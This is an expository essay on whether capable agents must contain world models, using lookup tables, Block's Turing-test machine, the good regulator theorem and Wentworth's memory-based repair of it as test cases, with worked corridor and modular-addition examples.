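# Lookup tables and memorisation as counterexamples to the claim that capable agents need world models

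## Lookup tables, world models and the objection

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A world model is the agent's internal model of what its surroundings contain, how they change, and what each action would do. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from direct loops between perception and action. Many engineers have since trained "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without a separate component for predicting what will happen.

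Several mathematical results support the claim that capable agents need world models. A necessity theorem (often called a "selection theorem" in the literature) lets us infer something about an agent's internal content or structure from how well it performs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a strong version, in which any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to those settings. The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an early attempt at a similar claim about controllers.

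The standard objection is that an agent without a world model could perform just as well by using a table that lists the right action for every situation it could meet. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes such an agent as a giant table that maps each sequence of past observations to a next action, and grants that any well-performing policy could have a table version. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, an essay from the same line of research, makes the point for finite environments. A finite table can come arbitrarily close to optimal play by listing the best action for more and more situations, so we can't infer anything about an agent's structure from a high score alone.

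How much this objection weakens the claim depends on what "contain a world model" means, and on whether the lookup table is merely conceivable or something that training might produce.

### Terms

A state is a description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, complete enough to predict what comes next. An action is a move available to the agent. The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to step right from cell 3. It lands in cell 4 nine times in ten and otherwise stays where it is, so P(4 | 3, right) = 0.9 and P(3 | 3, right) = 0.1. Anyone who has the whole function can simulate the surroundings under any course of action.

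A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. In general, the rule takes in the entire history of observations and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the present state can replace the history when the environment is fixed and known and the agent sees all of it. The definition doesn't specify how the agent carries out the rule. The objection relies on this, because it means that a table and a formula that give the same action for every input are the same policy.

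Regret measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. Richens and colleagues use a related measure, a failure rate δ. For every goal in the set, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best policy's chance. If δ = 0.1, the agent must have at least a 72% chance of success on a goal where the best policy has an 80% chance. The condition applies only to the agent's competence and does not restrict its design or training.

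A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input and retrieves it. By the test in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, an essay on how large such tables must be, a system is a lookup table if one can point to a row and say which single input it belongs to. A compressed table still counts as long as its rows can be identified. A finite table also needs a way to handle inputs that have no row, and the simplest is to take the same default action every time.

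Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using many adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. Researchers hold back other examples, the test data, and use them only to check the result. Memorisation means getting the training cases right by storing them individually, with no gain on unseen cases. A network generalises when it gets cases right that were not in the training data. Inspecting a network does not reveal labelled rows, so people who ask whether it is "just a lookup table" are usually asking whether it has memorised.

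### The corridor and addition modulo 113

Two small examples will serve throughout. Picture a corridor of n cells in a row, numbered from left to right. The agent sees which cell it occupies, receives the number of a different cell as its goal, and can step left or right. A lookup table for five cells looks like this:

| Present cell | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
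| 1 | – | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | left | – | right | right | right |
| 3 | left | left | – | right | right |
| 4 | left | left | left | – | right |
| 5 | left | left | left | left | – |

The agent can be in any of n cells, with n − 1 possible goals for each, so the table needs n(n − 1) entries, which is 20 for 5 cells and 9,900 for 100. The rule "go right if the goal lies to the right, otherwise left" gives the same actions and stays the same length however long the corridor is.

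Some agents mix the two. An agent could subtract its present cell from the goal cell and look up only the difference, which takes 8 entries for 5 cells and 198 for 100. By the row test this is not a lookup table, because many inputs share an entry, and the subtraction captures something about how the corridor is laid out. Readers of the essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* pointed out in reply that real programs are often mixtures of this sort. The essay's answer is that one can still separate the table part of a program from the part that computes.

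The other example is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock, but with 113 positions marked 0 to 112. One adds two numbers in the ordinary way and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 40 + 50 gives 90, but 100 + 50 gives 37, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

Each of the two inputs can take 113 values, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. In the main experiment of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30 per cent of these, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network receives every number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced tasks of this type in *Grokking* and compared them to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. They found that a network can jump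 from chance to near-perfect accuracy on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training data. This is called grokking, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internals of networks, describes it as a memorising solution giving way to a generalising one.

Modular addition involves no goal and no environment that changes over time, so on its own it cannot show that an agent needs a world model. It is useful because the complete table is small, the compact rule is known, and researchers can compare a trained network with both. The corridor is a task for an agent, but it is simpler than the setting of Richens and colleagues, where goals can have several stages (reach cell 2, then cell 5) and environments can involve chance.

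### Two senses of "contains a world model"

"World model" is used loosely to cover learned simulators, video generators and predictors of physical dynamics, and Zhu observes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Two meanings matter for the lookup table.

In the information sense, which Richens and colleagues use, an agent contains a world model if someone who knows that its policy performs well could compute all or part of the transition function from that policy. They look for the model only in the agent's choices, not in its internals.

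The corridor shows how choices can carry such information. Suppose an outsider has the five-cell table and knows that it always gets the agent to its goal and that each step in the middle of the corridor moves the agent by one cell, but doesn't know which way either action leads. The entry for cell 3 and goal 4 is "right". If "right" led from cell 3 to cell 2, the agent could reach cell 4 only by passing through cell 3 again, where the same entry would send it back to cell 2, so it would never arrive. "Right" must therefore lead from cell 3 to cell 4, and the outsider has recovered part of the transition function from a lookup table.

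In the mechanism sense, an agent contains a world model if it has internal states that stand for states of the world, updates them as the world changes, and uses them to choose actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a careful account of what "stand for" and "use" could mean in a network. Its example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network's intermediate activity may encode the robot's position on a floor plan in a form that a simple function, typically a linear one, can extract.

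They require more than being able to read the position off the network. They call the representation "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the position from the raw camera image, because otherwise the network has added nothing. They also consider it uninteresting to find the position inside a network whose output already reveals it. Finally, the stored position should affect behaviour, so that changing it makes the motors respond as though the robot were in the new place.

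A lookup table fails this standard. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves so far. They find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their criteria deliberately cover only the representation of the present state and leave out the effects of actions, so the mechanism sense as defined here requires somewhat more. It is closer to what John Wentworth wants from a theorem about agents in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022): a distinct subsystem that takes in observations, probably updates itself, and answers queries from whatever part of the agent is searching for a plan. Wentworth does not count proofs that an agent merely behaves as if it had such a subsystem.

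So the same table can contain a world model in the information sense and lack one in the mechanism sense. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A table is therefore not a counterexample to their theorem, though it is one to the stronger conclusion that readers may draw from the paper's title.

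A difficulty specific to the mechanism sense is that ruling out a lookup table does not show that an agent has a world model, because other mechanisms can lack one too. Altair mentions the rule "stay against the left wall", which gets an agent through any maze without loops. The rule is a few words long and uses neither a table nor a map of the maze. The corridor rule likewise depends on the order of the cells but predicts nothing. In other agents, the modelling is hard to locate. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Alex Flint sketched a procedure that repeatedly samples many possible worlds, weighs each by how well it fits the evidence, and slightly adjusts a plan accordingly, without ever storing a best guess about the actual world.

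### Three questions and the evidence for each

Debates about lookup tables tend to mix up three questions: whether a table that matches a capable agent could exist, whether it would hold information about the world, and whether training would produce it. In the hundred-cell corridor, a table of 9,900 entries plainly could exist, and we could work out from its entries which way the actions lead. These facts do not settle whether a network trained on some of the 9,900 cases would store them one by one or learn the rule.

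Thought experiments can show that competent behaviour does not logically require anything beyond a lookup table, but a table that is possible in principle may be far too large to build. Theorems about policies concern the information a policy contains. Because they start from the policy alone, they apply to both tables and networks and cannot be used to determine which one produced the policy.

Altair proposes to exclude tables by limiting description length, the number of bits needed to write a policy down in a fixed code, since a table keyed on past observations needs more rows with every step of history. The corresponding quantity for a network is capacity, the amount of arbitrary information that a network of a given size can store. Learning theory also covers how many examples a learner must see before it can be expected to do well on new ones. Counting arguments like these can show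 that a table would not fit, or that the training data could not have filled it, but they do not show what the network does instead.

The question about training has to be answered by experiment. On a task as small as addition modulo 113, researchers can check every possible input and change one training condition at a time, but this is very different from studying an agent that acts in the world. Inspecting larger trained systems, such as networks that play board games, comes closest to testing the mechanism sense directly. The main risk, which Li and colleagues guard against, is that a simple readout may find a pattern that the rest of the network does not use. Finding the pattern is therefore weak evidence until researchers alter it and see the behaviour change. Large language models let researchers study the question at the scale of systems in everyday use. Researchers can measure how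 much training text a model has stored, but they seldom control what it was trained on, and a single model may well retrieve some of its answers and compute others.

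## Thought experiments about tables that act intelligently

Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about lookup tables long before the recent theorems on world models. They were debating the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy observed that a machine with a stored response to every possible input could pass, although we would hardly call this thinking. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) credits them with the first sketch of the argument. Ned Block worked it out in full in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

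### Block's conversation machine

Block challenges the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A behaviourist, who explains mental terms through behaviour alone, could give this definition. Block speaks of a capacity because a paralysed or uncooperative person may be intelligent without ever responding. If something could have this capacity and plainly lack intelligence, the definition would be wrong.

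Block limits the conversation to an hour. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so a very large team could in principle go through them all and keep those in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team imagines what one person, Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer. The machine stores the conversations the team keeps. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, it finds those that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

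Another version stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on until the replies cover an hour of conversation. If the interrogator had only three things to say at each turn, the tree would need 3 replies for the first turn, 9 for the second and 27 for the third.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. He extends the argument from talk to action by noting that an intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures fit into a given time, so programmers could list a response to each sequence and produce a robot that acts like a person in every situation, using the kind of giant table that Altair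 describes.

One objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block answers with the example of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Once we learn his method, we stop treating his play as evidence of intelligence, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already depends on how behaviour is produced. Another objection is that the machine works only because the test has a fixed length. Block replies that people die, so no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

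Block was writing about intelligence, and his example applies to world models only in the mechanism sense. During a conversation, only the machine's place in the tree changes, and that place records the words exchanged so far. In the information sense, the machine contains a great deal, because an outsider could learn a lot about Aunt Bertha from her stored replies. Drew McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that a table for a robot would have to hold even more. Every branch must be physically possible, so the listed inputs would reflect "a ghostly model of the physics" around her.

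### How large the table would be

Block raised the problem of size himself. He borrows the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because only the interrogator's remarks branch, but with 50 remarks from each side it would still have (10^15)^50 = 10^750 complete branches. Block answers that he needs only a logically possible machine, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head.

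Shieber accepts the logical point and asks how long a conversation a table could sustain in our universe. His estimate is deliberately generous:

- Suppose matter could store one bit in every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the scale below which an attempt to store information would create a black hole. A cubic metre would then hold 10^105 bits.
- The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of at most 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold 10^184 bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10^200.
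- English carries about one bit per character, which means that each further character doubles the number of plausible conversations. After n characters there are about 2^n of them, and 2^n passes 10^200 when n is about 670.

That is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the limit would still be under five minutes. Shieber also cites work in quantum gravity suggesting that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, no matter how finely its matter can be divided. If that is right, Block's tapes cannot fit inside a head.

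A table the size of the universe would also be useless if signals took billions of years to cross it. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for the time needed to reach a stored answer, which reduces the longest Turing test the table could pass from 36.6 seconds to about 27. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre could pass a test of up to 5.6 seconds.

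These figures apply to a table that covers every conversation. A judge holds only a few, and a table for those few could be small. Shieber's 2007 paper uses a statistical argument to show that such a table is unlikely to pass if the judge picks conversations at random. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling more than 75% of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The guarantee requires the judge to choose unpredictably, because a short list of answers is enough if the makers know the questions in advance.

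McDermott gets a larger number by describing the test in more detail. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a turn, mostly words from a list of the 10,000 most common, and estimates that this allows 3.3 × 10^367 different inputs. Fifty exchanges then give about (10^367)^50 = 10^18,350 nodes. (McDermott prints 10^17,500, apparently a slip, though nothing in his argument depends on it.)

The problem also arises in arithmetic, as Hector Levesque pointed out in 2009 using long addition. A table for adding twenty ten-digit numbers needs an entry for each of 10^200 possible lists, while the school method of carrying digits fits on a page. Scott Aaronson generalised the contrast in a 2011 essay on computational complexity, the study of how the resources needed for a task grow with its size. A table for inputs of n digits needs 10^n rows, whereas the number of steps in school addition grows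 roughly in proportion to n. Aaronson argues that philosophers should take this difference seriously when they discuss what machines can do.

A defender of the behaviourist definition could therefore add that an intelligent system must avoid such explosive growth. Block replies that this concedes his point, because a limit on storage is a condition on the system's internals. He also doubts that we know whether human minds avoid this growth or only postpone it long enough. Shieber responds that limiting storage is a precise way to forbid memorisation, and that a long enough test can reveal from the outside whether a system of any physically possible size meets the limit. He claims only that Block's machine gives us no practical reason to doubt that passing the test guarantees intelligence, not that he has shown that it does.

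The counts don't rule out smaller programs that are partly tables. Block suggests combining a modest tree with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. In McDermott's example of such a trick, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A full tree needs a separate subtree for every possible name. A program can merge these subtrees, and so be smaller, by saving the name in a storage location and printing it when asked. That location, which the table lacks, is a very small piece of a model in the mechanism sense, because it stands for a fact about the judge, changes when the program receives a different name, and affects a later reply.

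### A table compiled from a mind

Even if the table is too large to exist, we can ask what would be true of it if it did. McDermott thinks Block is too quick to call the table mindless. He assumes that a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind and would have whatever beliefs and intentions she has, leaving conscious experience aside. The program runs a loop that reads a remark, updates the program's knowledge and replies. Software that translates programs into machine code often "unrolls" loops, writing out the repetitions one after another so that the program runs faster. Because the conversation lasts an hour and the possible inputs are finite, an automatic procedure could unroll this loop completely, producing a vast list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these remarks, print this reply". That list is a lookup table.

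The program's behaviour stays the same at every step. McDermott finds no step at which the intelligence would disappear, so he thinks we should grant the table whatever mental states we granted the original program.

The corridor example suggests caution about McDermott's argument, because a series of small steps can preserve behaviour throughout and still end in a different mechanism. Unrolling the corridor rule produces the table of 20 entries. Reversing the rule's single comparison changes all 20 answers, whereas changing one table entry changes only one. The argument makes it harder to dismiss the table as trivially unintelligent, but the table still lacks a world model in the mechanism sense, because unrolling removes the internal states that this sense requires.

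His argument about the tree is stronger. A tree of possible conversations describes only what a machine does at each point, and many mechanisms could follow it. Labelling one node among 10^18,350 takes about 61,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes, so the machine needs little memory to record its place. The hard part is working out the next place and the next reply. If the bits that recorded the machine's place also encoded Aunt Bertha's beliefs, and the machine used them to work out what she would say, it would contain a model of her while following the same tree.

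### Where the table came from

In his 2008 essay "GAZP vs. GLUT" (a GLUT is a giant lookup table), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks who or what filled in the entries. Correct entries are so unlikely to arise by chance that a table which talks like a person is strong evidence that something else worked out the answers. In McDermott's example, that would be the program the table was compiled from.

McDermott gives a different argument against tables that people write by hand. An actor who answered the judge live as Aunt Bertha would obviously be cheating. So would a troupe of actors who recorded answers to every possible next remark and played back the right one, or who recorded answers two remarks ahead. McDermott thinks the judge is still talking to the actors however long the delay between recording and playback, so he disqualifies any table they wrote.

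Block considers the machine unintelligent regardless of where its table came from. He says in a footnote that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would be equally simple. A table's history can explain why its answers are good without changing how the machine produces them.

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. A giant table is then not a direct counterexample, because finding the right table may require an agent-like search. The third possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, since someone still has to pick out the one that behaves like an agent.

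In the five-cell corridor, the table has 20 entries with two possible actions for each, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible tables. A few lines of code could print them all, but only one always gets the agent to its goal. Selecting that one takes 20 bits of information about the corridor. Someone who knows how the corridor works could supply this information by reasoning, but someone who knows nothing about it could also get it by running each table in the real corridor and keeping the one that never fails. This trial and error never needs to predict what an action will do.

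Natural selection works more like the second method, so the Sphex wasp, which a reader asked about in the discussion under Garrabrant's post, is a good test of the conjecture. The wasp always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. We could deny that it is an agent, or we could treat it as part of a larger agent that includes its ancestors, whose lives and deaths were a search for behaviour that worked. The environments they lived in would then be the "world model". If a world model can be anything that carries information about the world, and a search can be any process that yields information about outcomes, the conjecture is almost guaranteed to be true. Garrabrant wanted his definition to be broad enough to include evolution, but suspected that evolution could not get far beyond Sphex-like behaviour without producing creatures that do their own searching.

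Counting evolution as the modeller protects the conjecture by changing it from a claim about what is inside a capable agent to a broader claim about where the agent's abilities came from. The broader claim can be true of a wasp that has no model at all. The difference matters if the environment changes in a way that no ancestor faced, because a new routine may evolve over many generations, but the individual wasp has only the old one.

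A training run raises the same issue. In a comment on Wentworth's essay on agent-like structure, Alex Flint imagines a computer that sends out simple robots each day and builds the next day's robots to resemble the ones that did best. It is hard to locate a world model in this system. To speed it up, the engineers train a predictor on the robots' video recordings and have the computer search for robot policies that are predicted to do well. The computer now clearly has a world model, but the robots may be running the same simple policies as before. Knowing that a training process contained a world model therefore doesn't tell us whether the trained system has one.

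### The agent structure problem

The question has since become a research problem. *Agent structure problem*, a short statement by the research group Dovetail, describes it as the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. If the conjecture is true, the group argues, observers could use a system's behaviour to put a limit on how agentic it is. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without agent-like structure, and these might be safer to build.

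Wentworth's 2022 version starts from a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes. The hope is to show that such a system very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that to control something far away, a system must offset everything else that affects it. On this argument, the system must predict those effects, and whatever does the predicting is by definition a world model. This relies too heavily on the definition. If any process that offsets the effects counts as a model, a large enough table counts as well, and the conjecture no longer implies anything about the system's structure.

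Wentworth's version allows for tables and other odd cases as long as they are improbable. Flint tested this by imagining a computer set to wait a day and then take over many other computers through an unknown flaw in their software. The computer steers distant machines but has no model or plan. Eigil Rischel replied that almost no computer starts out in such a state unless a programmer put it there, and the programmer has a world model. Flint answered that a programmer is far more complicated than a single exploit, so the exploit is more likely to arise by chance. If simple things are more probable, an appeal to probability can count against agents as well as tables.

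Adam Jermyn's answer to Flint is more convincing. The exploit works only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas an agent that can plan would then look for another. Ruthenis likewise suggested requiring that the system steer robustly, like a thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it, and Wentworth said he had meant to include robustness all along. This requirement excludes any table that its makers filled in for only a few expected situations, but not one that lists a response to every possible attack, since that table would be perfectly robust. Excluding it requires a limit on size, such as Altair's limit on description length. A size limit also lets us judge the agent without looking into its history.

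### What follows from a possible table

Block's machine is logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. It would also be enough to refute a theorem saying that every well-performing policy, whatever its size, must run on a world model in the mechanism sense. McDermott cites a related point by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never meant to define thinking and needed his test to work only in the actual world. A table too large to exist in the actual world is no objection to that. Most people who say that capable agents need world models are also talking about systems that someone could build, so the mere possibility of the table is a weak objection to their claim.

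The replies that appeal to the table's size work only when there are too many situations to list. The complete table for addition modulo 113 needs 7 bits for each answer, or about 11 kilobytes, which a physical system could easily store. We cannot determine from a thought experiment whether a network trained on part of that table will store the whole table.

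## The good regulator theorem and limits on memory

An early necessity theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that anyone who designs a good controller must model the system it acts on. They drew the same conclusion about the brain, which has to regulate well enough for the organism to survive. Their proof supports a much weaker claim, which a lookup table easily satisfies. Half a century later, John Wentworth came closer to the original aim by limiting what the controller can remember.

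### What Conant and Ashby proved

A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady. Let S be the system's state, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome. The outcome is a fixed function of action and state, Z = ψ(R, S). The states occur with fixed probabilities p(S), and the regulator's policy is p(R | S), the probability of each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome:

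H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. Entropy is zero when the same outcome occurs every time, and it grows as the outcomes spread out. A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Z).

Suppose that cold and mild days are equally common, that an unheated room is at 10 degrees on a cold day and 20 on a mild one, and that a heater adds 10 degrees. A regulator that turns the heater on only on cold days keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy of its temperature is zero. If the regulator instead tossed a coin on cold days to decide whether to turn the heater on, the room would be at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and at 10 degrees otherwise, and the entropy would be 0.81 bits. Entropy does not depend on which outcome we want, so a regulator that held the room at 60 degrees every day would also score zero.

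According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action using a mapping h from S to R, which assigns exactly one action to each state.

To prove this, take an optimal regulator that sometimes chooses action r₁ and sometimes r₂ in the same state, and suppose the two actions lead to different outcomes. We can then move a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction favours the outcome that is already more common overall. This makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lowers its entropy. But the regulator is optimal, so the entropy was already as low as possible, and the two actions must therefore lead to the same outcome. In the heating example, moving probability on cold days from "off" to "on" raises the share of 20-degree days from three-quarters to one.

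In a given state, an optimal regulator may still choose at random among actions that lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of these actions and drop the others without changing H(Z). Doing this for every state leaves one action per state, which gives the mapping h from states to actions.

### Why a table counts as a model

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's behaviour seen through a mapping h. In their abstract, they also claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which would normally require a one-to-one correspondence. Their proof gives only a mapping, in which many states may share an action. We can write any mapping from a finite set of states as a table with one row per state, so an optimal lookup table is a "model" in their sense.

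A constant policy also counts as a model in the theorem's sense. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's location, since a function can be constant, but it carries no information about where the hole is. Similarly, in a corridor where the goal is always the rightmost cell, "right" is the correct action everywhere and the agent can ignore which cell it is in.

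Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points to a regulator at the other extreme that just copies the system's state, S, and outputs it. This counts as a model because the proof lets the regulator see S directly, so the regulator doesn't need to reconstruct it.

The word "simplest" does not exclude tables either. Conant and Ashby grant that other regulators may do equally well, but call them "unnecessarily complex". They mean regulators with randomness that doesn't affect the outcome, as when a golfer picks a new angle at random for each putt. Thobani expresses this as minimising H(R | S), the uncertainty about the action once we know the state, which is zero for every deterministic policy. A table with 10^750 rows is therefore as simple by this standard as a one-line rule that gives the same answers. A limit on description length would distinguish them, but the theorem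 doesn't include one.

The theorem shows that if an optimal regulator exists, some deterministic regulator performs equally well. It does not show that every good regulator is deterministic. Thobani adds that the deterministic one may be harder to build, since removing noise from a device can take extra work.

### The triviality objection and the internal model principle

Thobani argues more generally that if the definition of "model" covers a fixed putter, the claim that good regulators need models becomes trivial. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, still accepts that regulation requires internal models and says that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". On Thobani's argument, this sense is too weak to tell us anything about the thermostat's insides.

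A stricter result from control theory might seem to avoid the problem. The internal model principle says that, to cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly, a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate them, as Ruffini (2025) puts it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. The classical proof covers linear systems. Thobani examines a more general version that the control theorist W. M. Wonham published in 2018, in which a controller has an internal model if it meets two criteria:

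- While regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Each state of the source of disturbances corresponds to a different state of the controller.

These criteria rule out a constant controller whenever the source of disturbances changes, but not the suspension spring of a bicycle on uneven ground. Each ground height gives the spring a different length, and Thobani describes terrain on which the spring meets all the criteria. But the spring reflects the ground only because the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could use it to predict the terrain ahead.

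One could respond by requiring that the disturbances no longer affect the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock out of reach of the sea. If it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed permanently. The rock also emits radiation in a regular pattern, which serves as a clock. We can infer from the rock's location whether the first wave was high or low, and from its clock how many waves have passed, so together they determine the height of the present wave. We can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups, one for high waves and one for low waves. These groups alternate in step with the waves, and the rock meets both criteria.

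Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the rock models the waves. The first is that reading the wave height from the rock might require an infinite list of which clock states belong to which group. This reason is weak in the example itself, because anyone who can read the clock need only check whether the number of waves so far is odd or even. The second, better reason is that the rock doesn't use the correspondence for anything. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions about the system that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. This is close to the mechanism sense of "world model", and neither theorem establishes it.

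In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change the definition of a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it receives sensory input. They define the belief in each internal state as the set of environment states that can accompany it while regulation continues to succeed. They accept that the result may be trivial, as with a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so a "belief" that never changes. A table keyed on the whole history is a less trivial case, because it has a different internal state for each history and an observer could assign each one a different belief. The theorem therefore applies to Block's conversation machine, but it does not show that anything inside the machine works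 out those beliefs.

Ruffini instead says that a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the shortest description of the world shorter. He proves that the more a regulator simplifies the world's output, compared with leaving the world alone, the less likely it is that its program and the world's share little information. His definition is close to the information sense of "world model", so a lookup table can meet it.

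### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first changes the regulator's input from the system's state S to data X, from which it has to infer S. If the data determine S, Conant and Ashby's argument still works, and the simplest optimal action depends on X only through S. If they don't, the action depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data. Wentworth also replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected payoff, which makes this step easy. Two sets of data with the same posterior give the regulator the same decision problem, so it can respond to both in the same way. Wentworth was unsure whether this would hold for entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) later proved a version for regulators that minimise entropy with imperfect knowledge.

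This shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the posterior and then acts on it. The actual regulator could still be a lookup table from data to actions. To draw conclusions about the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth splits the information into two rounds. The regulator first receives X and chooses what to store in a memory M. It then receives further data Y, which determine the decision problem it faces (the "game"). It must choose its action using only M and Y.

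Suppose a parcel lies at the left or right end of the corridor, with equal probability. A detector gives three readings, each correct 80% of the time. The agent must decide what to remember before it learns which game it will play. Later, someone offers it a ticket that pays 1 if the parcel is on the left, at a price of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.90. The agent should buy whenever the probability that the parcel is on the left exceeds the price.

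| Readings of "left" | Probability of "left" | Price 0.10 | Price 0.50 | Price 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | decline | decline | decline |
| 1 | 0.20 | buy | decline | decline |
| 2 | 0.80 | buy | buy | decline |
| 3 | 0.985 | buy | buy | buy |

There are eight possible sequences of readings but only four posteriors, because the order of the readings doesn't matter. Wentworth's proof links the memory to the posterior through the agent's strategy, which is its list of best replies to all the games it might face:

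1. For a given x, the best reply to game y is the action r that maximises Σ P(s | x) u(s, r, y), where u is the payoff and the sum runs over the states s. The data affect this sum only through the posterior, so data with the same posterior call for the same strategy. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best strategy is unique.)
2. The set of games is "sufficiently rich" if, for any two different posteriors, at least one game has different best replies. Different posteriors then call for different strategies. In the example, the price of 0.90 separates two readings of "left" from three.
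3. The agent acts on M and Y alone, so two sets of data that leave the same memory produce the same strategy. An optimal agent must therefore store different memories for different posteriors.
4. If the memory also holds as little information as possible, it cannot distinguish between data that have the same posterior. "Left, left, right" and "right, left, left" must leave the same memory.

The memory M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior (Wentworth calls them isomorphic). This doesn't determine how the agent encodes the posterior, so the four memories could be probabilities, counts or arbitrary labels.

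### Does a table of best replies escape?

The agent could avoid storing a posterior by storing the answers instead. After one reading of "left", it could remember "buy, decline, decline" and later look up the answer for whichever price it is offered, without ever calculating a probability.

The conclusion still holds, because only four such lists can occur, one for each posterior, so anyone who knows how reliable the detector is can recover the posterior from the list. With many closely spaced prices, they could recover it without knowing the detector's reliability. An agent that buys at every price below 0.20 and at none above it has stored the probability 0.20 in another form. The proof depends on this, since its second step recovers the posterior from the strategy.

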